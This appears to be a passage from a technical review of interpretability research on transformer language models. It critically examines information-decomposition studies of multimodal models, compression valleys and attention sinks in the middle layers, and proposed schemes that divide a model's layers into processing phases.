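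The second study's measure of synergy is also broad, but for a different reason. When noise replaces the text, the model receives neither the question nor the options, so it has no basis for choosing a letter. In one example from Xiu and colleagues, all four models assign each letter a probability of exactly 25% when given only the image. Nearly everything the image contributes must therefore count as synergy, including reading off a colour. This explains why synergy tracks the accuracy lost when the image is removed, and it makes synergy here closer to a measure of image use than of difficult joint reasoning.

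In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied BATCH to models that take in video and sound. They kept the instruction in place in all three runs, so the text was not a source, and decomposed only the information that video and sound add. Most of this information was unique to one of the two, mainly the video, even for questions designed to need both. The same use of a picture can therefore count as synergy with the question or as unique to vision, depending on whether the analysis treats the question as a source or as given.

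### Too many bits for a label

The table in the first study would be impossible if the target were a label, because a source can't give more information about a label than the label's entropy. An entropy of 24.5 bits requires at least about 24 million possible labels, but the answers to a sample of 900 questions have at most 9.8 bits of entropy, even if they all differ. Even the smallest total in the table, 13.6 bits, would require more than 12,000 different answers.

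If the values are in bits as stated, the target must therefore be the logit that the appendix describes, because a logit is continuous and this limit doesn't apply to it. But the logit of the correct answer measures how strongly the model supports that answer, not which answer it is. A question vector could predict it well by indicating that the question is easy, without containing any information about colour. High language-unique information about this target is thus weak evidence that visual content has reached the question positions.

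The values remain hard to believe even for a logit. For a single-number target, 25.6 bits means that the two averages leave only about 4 parts in $10^{16}$ of the logit's variance unexplained. That is close to the precision limit of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, and a reduced average over many positions couldn't plausibly predict anything so exactly.

One possible cause is the flow. An invertible function of one source preserves that source's information about the target. In the main text, the flow transforms only the sources, which meets this condition. The appendix describes flows that take a source and the target together, which doesn't. For example, the function that turns $(x,y)$ into $(x+1000y,\,y)$ is invertible. If $x$ and $y$ are independent with equal variance, the transformed pair has a correlation of almost 1, and the formula gives about 10 bits of information where there was none.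 (If such a flow reached its stated goal of a standard Gaussian pair, the correlation would instead be zero, whatever the relation was before.)

The division into four parts raises another problem. Redundancy is the smaller of the two individual amounts, so subtracting it should leave one source with no unique information, but both sources have some in five of the six rows. In ChooseAttr, the image has 3.14 bits in total (1.13 + 2.01) and the question has 15.31. Redundancy should therefore be 3.14 bits rather than 1.13, the image should have no unique information, and synergy should be 3.72 bits, or 20% of the total. The same correction raises synergy to 28% for ChooseCat and leaves it between 2.5% and 7% for the other types. Language-unique information would still average 78%, so this error alone wouldn't reverse the conclusion. Averaging over several runs could explain the pattern if the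 source that provided more information varied between runs, but Wu and colleagues don't report this.

They do warn that the parts are working approximations and that readers should treat absolute values with caution. They place more weight on the order of the parts and the shape of the curves, which stayed similar across pooling methods and numbers of components. However, none of these checks changes the target or tests the method on data with a known answer.

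### Cutting the path from image to question

Wu and colleagues also tested their account with attention knockout, blocking the question positions in LLaVA-1.6-7B from attending to the image in all 32 layers at once. They argued that if the model normally moves visual evidence to these positions, the knockout should trap that evidence in the image vectors and raise vision-unique information. It should also raise synergy and the total, because the model would have to process its inputs less efficiently. The table gives the percentage changes at the last layer.

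| Question type | Unique to vision | Synergy | Total | Unique to language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChooseRel | +18.1 | +25.9 | +8.6 | +7.7 |
| LogicalObj | +7.7 | +9.8 | +4.1 | +3.8 |
| QueryAttr | 0 | +25.2 | +10.0 | +9.5 |
| CompareAttr | −86.3 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| ChooseAttr | +6.0 | −5.0 | −2.1 | −3.3 |
| ChooseCat | +4.5 | −3.9 | −0.9 | −2.7 |

Only ChooseRel and LogicalObj fit all three predictions. Wu and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the nature of the questions, suggesting, for example, that redundancy gives the model other routes in ChooseAttr and ChooseCat. They had expected smaller effects there, but not changes in the opposite direction. Some of the percentages also describe very small amounts. For example, the 18.1% rise in ChooseRel is from 0.72 to 0.85 bits.

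The last column is the most serious problem for their interpretation. The image comes before the question, so after this cut the question vectors contain no information from the image. If most of the language-unique information were translated visual evidence, it should have collapsed. Instead, it rose for three question types and fell by at most 3.3% for the others. The target may also have changed, because the last position can still attend to the image directly and the answer's logit will differ. But the amount of language-unique information is nearly the same with or without visual content in the question vectors, so it can't show that the visual content was there.

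The cut can't trap anything in the image vectors either. Under the causal mask, these vectors never depend on the question, so the cut doesn't change them. Any change in vision-unique information must come from the target, the question vector or the estimation.

The knockouts by Zhang and colleagues better support the idea that visual details pass through the question positions. Modal transduction may therefore be roughly right about where the information goes, although these decompositions don't establish it.

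### Early layers that read as empty

The silent phase in the second study depends on how Xiu and colleagues treat low-confidence predictions. An early layer may give almost no probability to any answer letter. If "A" then gets 0.02% and the other letters less, rescaling them to sum to 100% could turn a meaningless difference into a confident choice. To prevent this, they add up the scores of all the options and, if the sum is below 0.3, replace the prediction with a uniform distribution:

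$$\hat{P}(y) = \begin{cases} P(y) & \text{if the options' total score is at least } 0.3 \\ 1/K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options. If all predictions at a layer fall below the threshold, they are all the same and carry no information, regardless of what the model's vectors contain. Even if LLaVA already had the colour at the question positions in layer 10, the decomposition would still give zero, because the logit lens reads only the last position and no letter is decodable there.

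The threshold can also create sudden rises. Suppose a layer gives "A" a probability of 0.29 and the other three letters nothing. The rule changes this to 25% for each letter. At 0.31, it gives "A" 100%. The uncertainty about the letter falls from 2 bits to zero because of a small change in confidence. Fang and colleagues point out that this can happen separately in each of the three runs, which changes the unique and synergistic parts without any change in the evidence. They use a gradual correction instead:

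$$\tilde{P}(y) = \rho\,P(y) + (1-\rho)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \rho = \min\left(1, \frac{m}{\tau}\right)$$

The total score of the options is $m$ and the threshold is $\tau$. With $\tau$ still at 0.3, $m = 0.29$ now gives "A" about 97.5%, so nothing special happens at 0.3. Fang and colleagues also report that their reference analysis of 20 vision-language models broadly agrees with Xiu and colleagues, including on the layer-wise patterns. This agreement makes a simple error in one group's code less likely, but it is weaker evidence about the model because both analyses rely on BATCH.

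Xiu and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 on four models and found almost no difference. But they tested only final predictions, where a model that follows instructions gives most of its probability to the letters. The threshold matters more in intermediate layers.

In the same four models, they also replaced the average embeddings with the last vector or the coordinate-wise maximum. Synergy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench was 1.112 in all three cases, and no other value changed by more than 0.007. They take this as evidence of robustness. It also suggests that the source vectors hardly affect the result, which depends almost entirely on the three predictions. If so, the layer-wise curve mainly compares the predictions the logit lens can decode with both inputs, with only the text and with only the image.

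The jump at the last layer has a similar weakness, because the logit lens suits that layer best and a sudden improvement there may reflect a better match with the decoder. The last layer can't be taking anything essential from the image, since Palacios and colleagues could skip the last five layers for the image without harm. It could still combine the question's requirements with visual content that had reached the last position earlier, or just convert a finished answer into a letter.

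### Synergy during visual instruction tuning

Xiu and colleagues also repeated LLaVA-1.5's training and measured the final predictions at four checkpoints in each of its two stages. Synergy and language-unique information stayed low during the first stage, which trains only the connector, and rose markedly during the second, visual instruction tuning. Synergy became the largest part in the 7-billion-parameter version, while language-unique information grew more and became the largest part in the 13-billion-parameter version.

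They conclude that the model learns fusion mainly during instruction tuning. This is plausible, because only this stage changes the layers in which image and text meet. But the same stage also trains LLaVA to give short answers in the requested format. A model that can answer correctly but begins with "The" gives little probability to the answer letters, and the threshold then removes what information there is. Language-unique information rises at the same time, which suggests that learning the format contributes to the growth, since the underlying language model could already answer many text questions. Plotting the total probability of the letters at each checkpoint would show how much it contributes.

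### Tests that could decide between them

Both estimators first need to be tested on data with known synergy. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this. Its method, Flow-PID, resembles PID Flow but uses a separate flow for each source and for the target, so it preserves the information between them. On artificial data with a true synergy of 0.56 and no redundancy, BATCH estimated synergy at 0.15 and Flow-PID at 0.30, and both estimated redundancy at about 0.1. Either kind of estimator can therefore miss much of the synergy, and the low values in the first study deserve particular caution. On images, questions and answers from the VQA 2.0 dataset, Flow-PID estimated high synergy (0.76), so a Gaussian method doesn't always show language dominating.

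The prompts with yellow and red shirts could then be used to test LLaVA-1.5-7B. They involve only two colours, two rules and two answers, so simple classifiers trained on the image vectors, the question vectors or both could show what each predicts, without either estimator. Running the analysis once with sources from the input and once with sources from each layer would directly test whether the choice of sources reverses the result.

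Activation patching would show when the model combines the colour with the rule. One prompt could have a yellow shirt and the rule "A if yellow", so its answer is A. A researcher could copy the vector at that prompt's last position, after a given layer, into three other prompts. The model's answers to those three prompts would depend on what the vector contains after that layer.

| Content of the copied vector | Yellow shirt, "A if red" | Red shirt, "A if yellow" | Red shirt, "A if red" |
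|---|---|---|---|
| Neither colour nor rule | B | B | A |
| Colour only | B | A | B |
| Rule only | A | B | B |
| Finished letter | A | A | A |

If the pattern in the bottom row appears around layer 20 and persists, the jump that Xiu and colleagues see at the last layer is a change in how the answer is expressed. If it appears only at the last layer, they are right that the decisive combination happens there. A vector that holds both colour and rule without having combined them could also produce this pattern, so a linear probe for the letter would have to confirm that they have been combined. Copying the vectors at the question positions in the same way would test the account by Wu and colleagues, under which these positions should contain the colour well before layer 20.

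## What compression in the middle layers means

Researchers can avoid choosing sources and a target by measuring only how many directions a layer's vectors spread over. But the results of this approach also seem to conflict. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) found that the vectors have the most dimensions in the early to middle layers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that the vectors in the middle layers have unusually low entropy, which should mean they occupy few directions. Later papers call this dip a compression valley.

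### Dimension across many prompts

Cheng and colleagues took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and ran them through five models, each with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. At each layer, they represented each sequence by the vector at its last position. They analysed the sequences in groups of 10,000, so each group forms a cloud of 10,000 points at each layer, in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

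The intrinsic dimension of such a cloud is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally with little loss. Points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it takes three coordinates to locate each of them in a room. To estimate it, Cheng and colleagues compare the distances from each point to its neighbours. In the simplest version of the method, $\mu_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its second-nearest neighbour, divided by the distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly within each small region of a $d$-dimensional cloud, then

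$$P(\mu_i > m) = m^{-d}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten, so these distances become more nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. Cheng and colleagues used an estimator called GRIDE, which compares more distant neighbours in the same way, because noise can distort the shortest distances.

The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10 in every model, far below 4,096. In four models it was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20, and in OPT from about layer 17 to layer 23. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low in every layer. The peak also grew as Pythia trained, so it depends on something the models learn about language. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) also measures the intrinsic dimension of last-position vectors.

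### Information imbalance

To find out what changes at the peak, Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance, which tests whether points that are close together in one space are also close together in another:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i} r^{B}_{i}$$

For each point $i$, $r^B_i$ is the rank in space $B$ of its nearest neighbour in space $A$, where rank 1 is the nearest point. With 10,000 points, an average rank of 500 gives an imbalance of 0.1. If the neighbours in $A$ are no closer in $B$ than random points, the average rank is about 5,000 and the imbalance is about 1. The imbalance can differ by direction, because $A$ may predict neighbours in $B$ better than $B$ predicts neighbours in $A$.

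The imbalance from each layer to the first layer peaks at roughly the same depth as the dimension, so prompts that are neighbours at that depth were mostly not neighbours in the first layer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the layers around this peak no longer contain the information in the initial vectors. The injectivity theorem makes that loss unlikely for most of these models, but the distances between vectors evidently no longer reflect that information.

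Probes support the idea that the vectors become more abstract. The accuracy of probes for sentence length and for the presence of particular words falls through the peak. Probes that detect swapped words, odd word choices or an implausible order of events are most accurate at or near the peak. Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict text better. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and the average surprise at the next token was 0.65, but this comes from only 15 pairs of model and text collection, and pairs that share a model are not independent.

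### Entropy across the tokens of one prompt

Skean and colleagues build a matrix from a single prompt, with one row for each token's vector at a given layer. Let $\sigma_j$ be the singular values of this matrix. Each $\sigma_j^2$ is the total squared length of the tokens along one of the matrix's principal directions, so its share of the whole is

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

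The matrix entropy $H$ is zero if all the tokens lie along one line and largest if they use all the available directions equally. Eight equally used directions give an entropy of 3 bits. $H$ measures the shape of the token representations, not uncertainty about the text.

In Pythia-410M, the matrix entropy drops markedly in the middle layers and then recovers. It stays high in BERT, and it changes less with depth in Mamba than in Pythia. Among image models, Skean and colleagues found a similar drop and recovery in AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, but not in four models trained on other tasks. They conclude that left-to-right prediction makes a model filter its input in the middle layers.

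They also link the valley to good embeddings, which are vectors that other programs can use to classify or group texts. On 32 such tasks, the best intermediate layer beat the last layer by 2% to 16% on average. But intermediate layers also beat the last one in BERT and Mamba, which do not have Pythia's deep valley. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that texts separate cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy has begun to rise. The valley and the good embeddings may therefore occur at similar depths without one causing the other.

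### Why dimension can rise while entropy falls

Intrinsic dimension describes the last-position vectors across prompts, while matrix entropy describes the token vectors within each prompt. The last-position vectors can therefore spread over many dimensions even when each prompt's token vectors concentrate along one direction. In Llama 3 8B, intrinsic dimension peaks between about layers 6 and 20, where matrix entropy is very low.

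The choice of object doesn't fully explain the difference, however. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of the 1,024 tokens within each prompt. Averaged over 2,244 prompts, it also peaked in the early to middle layers. The entropy studies also examined tokens within a single prompt, but they found the opposite pattern.

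| Study | One point is | Quantity | Early to middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The last token of one prompt | Intrinsic dimension | Peak |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Any token of one prompt | Intrinsic dimension | Peak |
| Skean and colleagues | Any token of one prompt | Matrix entropy | Valley |

The remaining difference comes from how length affects each quantity. Intrinsic dimension depends on the ratios between distances to nearby points, so one remote point among 1,024 hardly affects it. Matrix entropy depends on squared lengths measured from zero, so a single vector 1,000 times as long as the others counts a million times as much as each of them and can determine the result.

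Shuffling also has opposite effects in the two studies of dimension. It raises the peak within a prompt but lowers the dimension across prompts. A high dimension is therefore not a general sign that a model has understood a text.

### One very long vector

Language models do produce vectors this long. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the valley mainly to the first position, which often holds a special token that marks the beginning of the text. In the early layers, a few numbers in this position's vector, known as massive activations, grow to thousands of times the usual size.

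Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* how massive activations arise. In one or two early feed-forward blocks, certain outputs grow with the square of the input's component along a particular direction. The first position can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear operation to it in every prompt, and this turns its vector towards that direction. In the seven models Sun and colleagues tested, over 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them elsewhere in the text.

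The residual connection then preserves the large values until a few of the last blocks cancel them by adding almost exactly their negatives. In the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, the values appear at layer 7 and disappear at layers 35 and 36. This explains why Skean and colleagues saw the entropy drop clearly after each residual addition but only mildly in the separate outputs of attention and the feed-forward block.

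The same position usually becomes an attention sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give each head a sink score, the average weight that all positions place on the first one:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \alpha_{t,\text{first}}$$

The sink rate of a layer is the share of its heads with a score of at least 0.3. In six models given mathematics problems, the first vector grew longer, the entropy fell and the sink rate rose at nearly the same layers. Layer-to-layer changes in the first vector's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the sink rate.

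In Pythia, all three effects had appeared by about step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the model at step 1 and next at step 1,000, so the effects may have appeared at different times in between.

### How one vector lowers the entropy

A short proof shows that the first vector alone can produce a valley. The largest squared singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the greatest total squared length that the tokens have along any single direction, so it must be at least their total along the first token's direction. Let $M$ be the first token's squared length, $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and $\theta_i$ the angle between token $i$ and the first token. Then

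$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \sum_{i \neq 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i = M + \alpha R$$

The alignment $\alpha$ is the share of the other tokens' squared length that lies along the first token's direction. The total squared length is $M + R$, so the top direction's share is at least

$$p = \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

The entropy is highest when the remaining length is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, which gives an upper limit when one direction dominates:

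$$H \le -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) + (1-p)\log_2(r-1)$$

For example, suppose the first token has length 1,000, the other 100 tokens each have length 1, and the alignment is 0.1. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 100, so the top direction has at least 1,000,010 / 1,000,100, or 99.991%, of the total squared length. The entropy is at most 0.0019 bits, compared with a maximum of 6.66 bits for 101 tokens.

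The other 100 vectors need not have changed. The table compares four cases with the same alignment. "Spread out" means that the parts of the vectors that don't lie along the first token's direction are at right angles to one another. Entropy is in bits.

| Length of first token | Other 100 tokens | Share of top direction | Entropy, all tokens | Entropy without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length 1, spread out | 11.7% | 6.38 | 6.40 |
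| 1,000 | Length 1, spread out | 99.991% | 0.0019 | 6.40 |
| 1,000 | Length 1, all identical | 99.991% | 0.0013 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Length 100, spread out | 55.0% | 3.98 | 6.40 |

Between the first and second rows, the entropy falls almost to zero even though the ordinary tokens don't change. Between the second and third, those tokens become identical, yet the entropy of the whole matrix falls by only 0.0006 bits. In the last row it rises back to about 4 bits because the ordinary vectors have grown longer, with no change in direction. An entropy valley of this kind therefore shows when one vector is long relative to the rest, but it is almost no evidence of whether the other vectors have become more alike.

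In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy is close to the upper limit from this argument. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues take this as evidence that massive activations cause the compression. These activations do cause the low entropy, but the match also shows that the entropy in those layers reflects little besides the first token.

### Preventing the massive activation

In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first position. The vector at that position, normally at least a hundred times as long as the others, then stayed within twice their length. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero.

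This is good evidence that the massive activation produces both the valley and the sinks in this model. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the first vector grows in several steps, and only removing all of them eliminated the compression. In some models the sinks remained even after the entropy recovered. In Gemma 7B, a similar imbalance arises instead because the first vector is long from the start and the others shrink.

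It is less clear how spread out the ordinary tokens are after the ablation, because the study's text gives the entropy in bits but some plot captions label it as normalised. If 0.5 means half of the maximum, the tokens use many directions, but if it means half a bit, they are still about as concentrated as tokens spread equally over only 1.4 directions. The ablation also removes the sinks, so the heads' attention shifts elsewhere and the other tokens' vectors change too.

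Sun and colleagues separated the two effects by training 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sink ratio measures how much heads attend to the first position.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
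| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function applied to each number separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Attention sinks can thus exist with activations only a few per cent of the usual size, and the models predict text equally well. Sun and colleagues did not measure matrix entropy, but its valley would probably be much shallower in these models. If so, a model does not need a deep valley to process language well.

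### Mix, Compress and Refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build a theory of three phases on these observations, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine. (Other researchers have divided the layers differently.)

In the Mix phase, which covers up to the first 20% of the layers, attention is spread widely and tokens gather context from one another. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure this with a mixing score, the average entropy of each position's attention weights, which is about 0.7 to 0.75 in this phase. The phase ends when the massive activation appears, which in some models happens after the first layer.

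The Compress phase runs from about 20% to 85% of the model's depth. In this phase, heads direct much of their attention to the sink, so they add little to the residual stream. According to the theory, this stops tokens from mixing too much, while the model keeps the main content in a few dominant directions.

In the Refine phase, from 85% of the depth to the end, the vectors become more equal in length. The first vector goes from more than 1,000 times the average length of the others to less than 10 times, mostly because the others grow, which they start to do at 40% to 60% of the depth. Many heads attend to a token's own position or the one before it, and the model refines its prediction of the next word. In a 32-layer model, the boundaries between phases would fall after about layers 6 and 27.

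Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the theory to explain why different tasks work best at different depths. Linear probes for classification were most accurate at 25% to 75% of the depth. When the researchers used the logit lens to read answers to multiple-choice questions, accuracy hardly improved before 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose sharply. This fits a model that first builds a general description of its input and later uses it to predict the next word. But part of the difference may be because the logit lens can miss information that a probe detects.

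### The tokens other than the first

Because of the causal mask, the first vector depends only on its own token. If that token is a fixed start marker, the vector at each layer is the same for every prompt, so the vector that contributes most to the valley contains no information about the text.

Its length does not keep components from using the other tokens either. Pre-norm models rescale each position's input separately, so a component receives all positions at about the same length. Components therefore receive much the same input in the second row of the worked example as in the first.

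These points cast doubt on some common readings of the valley. One vector in each prompt could make normalised entropy drop nearly to zero in the middle layers, so such a drop doesn't establish that the other vectors have collapsed. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) finds this drop in an ordinary model, but not in one whose layers vary in width, and concludes that the ordinary model's token representations have collapsed.

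The simplest test would be to leave out the first row of the matrix and recompute the entropy at every layer. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, comes close to this by rescaling every token vector to the same length. He ran 256 texts through the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B and pooled about 31,000 token vectors. He then subtracted the average vector, which Skean and colleagues did not do, and computed the effective rank, the number of equally used directions that would give the same entropy.

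| Layer | Lengths | Share of top direction | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | As they are | 99.5% | 1.06 |
| 14 | Equal | 5.8% | 309 |
| Last | As they are | 13.4% | 193 |
| Last | Equal | 13.1% | 192 |

Before rescaling, the middle layer appears to use a single direction, although the first tokens make up less than 1% of the pool. After rescaling, this extreme compression disappears, and the middle layer is more spread out than the last layer. The extreme compression also disappears under RankMe, a related measure that gives less weight to the dominant directions, although the middle layer still scores slightly lower than the last one (718 against 765).

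Wang's result covers two layers of one small model. It also pools tokens from many texts, so the tokens within a single text could still be more alike in the middle layers. Some findings by Skean and colleagues suggest that their entropy measure depends partly on content. In Pythia-410M, prompts with more repeated tokens had lower entropy in the middle layers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses matrix entropy to judge which layers are informative, and finds peaks near layer 27 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 28 in Qwen3-4B. By the argument above, however, a rise towards such a peak could come partly from longer ordinary vectors rather than from new information.

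### Attention that continues in the middle layers

The evidence that mixing halts is also weaker than the name of the phase suggests. The mixing score falls only to between 0.3 and 0.4, about half its earlier value. Even a low score doesn't rule out transfer, because a head scores zero whether it places all its weight on one relevant word or on the sink.

The sink rate also doesn't show that heads are idle. A head counts as a sink if the first position receives an average of at least 30% of its attention, so up to 70% can go to other positions. Heads could therefore still transfer a lot of information between positions even if the sink rate were 1.0 in every middle layer. Because the first position's value vector is close to zero, another token can determine most of a head's output even with a small attention weight.

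The interventions on Llama 2 7B, Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B also showed important transfers of facts, example classes and image details at relative depths between about 0.25 and 0.67, within the supposed Compress phase.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the strength of attention sinks in the middle layers varies with the prompt, while mixing in the early layers hardly changes. This fits a different account, in which many middle-layer heads do little on most prompts and become active when the text contains what they respond to. Heads do less broad averaging across tokens after the early layers, but they still transfer information selectively.

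## What a processing phase is and which schemes have been proposed

Mix-Compress-Refine is one of several schemes that divide a transformer's layers into phases. A phase is a run of consecutive layers that does one kind of work, with a measurable change at each end. Most measurements plotted against layer depth have a steep part and a flat part, so it is easy to mistake these parts for separate phases.

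### Four conditions for a phase

A proposed phase should meet four conditions:

1. Something measurable changes at its borders. The change there should be faster than the change within the phases on either side. A straight line from layer 1 to layer 32 has no border, however much its two ends differ.
2. Independent measures agree on the borders. Two measures that both use the model's output matrix, for example, may change together only because of that matrix.
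3. The borders are stable across inputs and models. They may stay at the same relative depth or after the same number of layers, but a scheme should specify which.
4. Disturbing its layers has a distinct effect. Deleting layers in one phase should damage something different from what the same deletion damages in another.

### Gradual refinement

The main alternative to processing in phases is iterative inference, in which every layer does much the same work and moves the prediction slightly closer to its final form. This fits the design of the residual stream, since each layer only adds an update to what is already there.

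*A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2024) gives numerical support for this view. In a range of open models, each layer improves next-token prediction by about the same factor. The pattern also holds for RWKV and Mamba models, which do not use standard attention. By this measure, a model reaches half of its predictive capability halfway through its layers.

"Half" makes sense here only on a multiplicative scale. Suppose each of 32 layers multiplies the prediction error by 0.866, so that it falls from 1 to 0.01. After layer 16 the error is 0.1, which is halfway on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, 91% of the fall has already happened, so the choice of axis can make a steady process look like a fast early phase and a plateau with a border between them.

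A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. Suppose each token's prediction becomes correct at a single layer, and these layers are spread evenly over the stack. Average accuracy then rises in a straight line, although no individual prediction improves gradually. Steady progress does not rule out phases either, because layers could do different kinds of work and still improve the prediction by the same factor.

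### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues first asked how well language models tolerate damage to their layers. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on one million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they deleted each layer in turn, so that the residual stream skipped it. In a second test, they swapped each layer with an adjacent one.

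Most of these changes did little harm. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original's prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, so the order of neighbouring layers seems to matter little. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections make any single layer less important by creating many short paths through the network. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, perhaps because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, or because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

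Deleting or moving the first layer, by contrast, ruined the predictions, which became very uncertain instead of settling on one wrong word. Lad and colleagues therefore regard this layer as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in Pythia but mostly left GPT-2's predictions unchanged.

These tests separate the layers at either end of the stack from those in the middle. They don't justify dividing the middle further, because deleting layers anywhere in it does little harm.

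### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues added other measurements to divide the middle layers, and arrived at four stages. They give no exact borders, so the depths in the table are approximate.

| Stage | Relative depth | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Fragile first layer, attention to nearby tokens |
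| Feature engineering | Up to 0.5 | Builds features from the context | Success of probes and patching, little progress in the logit lens |
| Prediction ensembling | 0.5–0.9 | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons, fast progress in the logit lens |
| Residual sharpening | 0.9–1 | Removes features and candidates that no longer help | Suppression neurons, large feed-forward outputs |

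To look for detokenization, they measured the share of attention that each position gives to the previous five tokens. This share is largest in the early layers, where attention outputs are also large compared with feed-forward outputs. They also found individual heads that appear to join word pieces. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to the last piece. The patching experiments on artificially split words in Llama 2 7B give stronger evidence for a detokenization stage.

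The evidence for feature engineering comes largely from earlier probing and patching studies by other researchers. Lad and colleagues add that the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction in these layers. But the logit lens often fails to decode information in early layers, so this may be weak evidence about the model.

Prediction neurons are feed-forward neurons that strongly raise the scores of a few tokens and hardly affect the rest. Suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few tokens. Lad and colleagues identified both kinds by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix. Across 11 models, prediction neurons appeared around the middle layers and were most common at a relative depth of about 0.85. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumbered them. The order was the same across model families, but the densities were five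 to eight times as high in the Phi models as in GPT-2, with prediction neurons making up nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer.

Prediction neurons become more common at the point where the logit lens starts to approach the final prediction. These measures aren't independent, because both use the output matrix. They show that after the midpoint, the model writes more in the directions that this matrix converts into token scores, but the candidates could have formed earlier in other directions. The shift from attention to feed-forward output doesn't depend on the output matrix, but it is less consistent, since attention output grows again in GPT-2's final layer.

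The name "ensembling" reflects the idea that many neurons vote on the next token. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained probes on prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Probes on several neurons did better than probes on one, and sometimes better than the model itself. This is weak evidence of voting, because a classifier with more inputs usually does better, whether or not the model combines those inputs in the same way.

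The name "sharpening" is also only partly accurate, because in some Pythia models the logit lens predictions became less certain in the final layers. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons can reduce excessive confidence in the top token as well as remove weaker candidates.

They also warn that the stages have fuzzy borders and can overlap. The stages describe averages over many tokens, and particular tasks, such as recalling a fact, may proceed differently. The scheme therefore doesn't predict what happens to any one token at a given layer.

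### Guess, then refine

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler sequence, in which early layers predict common words and later layers correct these predictions. They applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models continued Wikipedia passages. More than 75% of the predictions decoded from Pythia's first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of its final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions had changed by the final layer. Early predictions of rare tokens almost always changed.

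It is less certain that the model itself makes these guesses. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it should fall back on common words when a vector contains little information about the next token. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens's training exaggerated this tendency by reducing the influence of "the" on the training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common prediction in the early layers, which makes a simple training bias unlikely. But the result would be the same if the early vectors contained little readable information about the next token and the model had made no guess at all.

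The boundary between phases is clearer in tasks with fixed answers. Gupta and colleagues used four such tasks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The valid options rose to the top of the decoded predictions, usually within the first half of the layers. In the remaining layers, the top rank shifted among these options. Gupta and colleagues call these two phases option collection and option reasoning.

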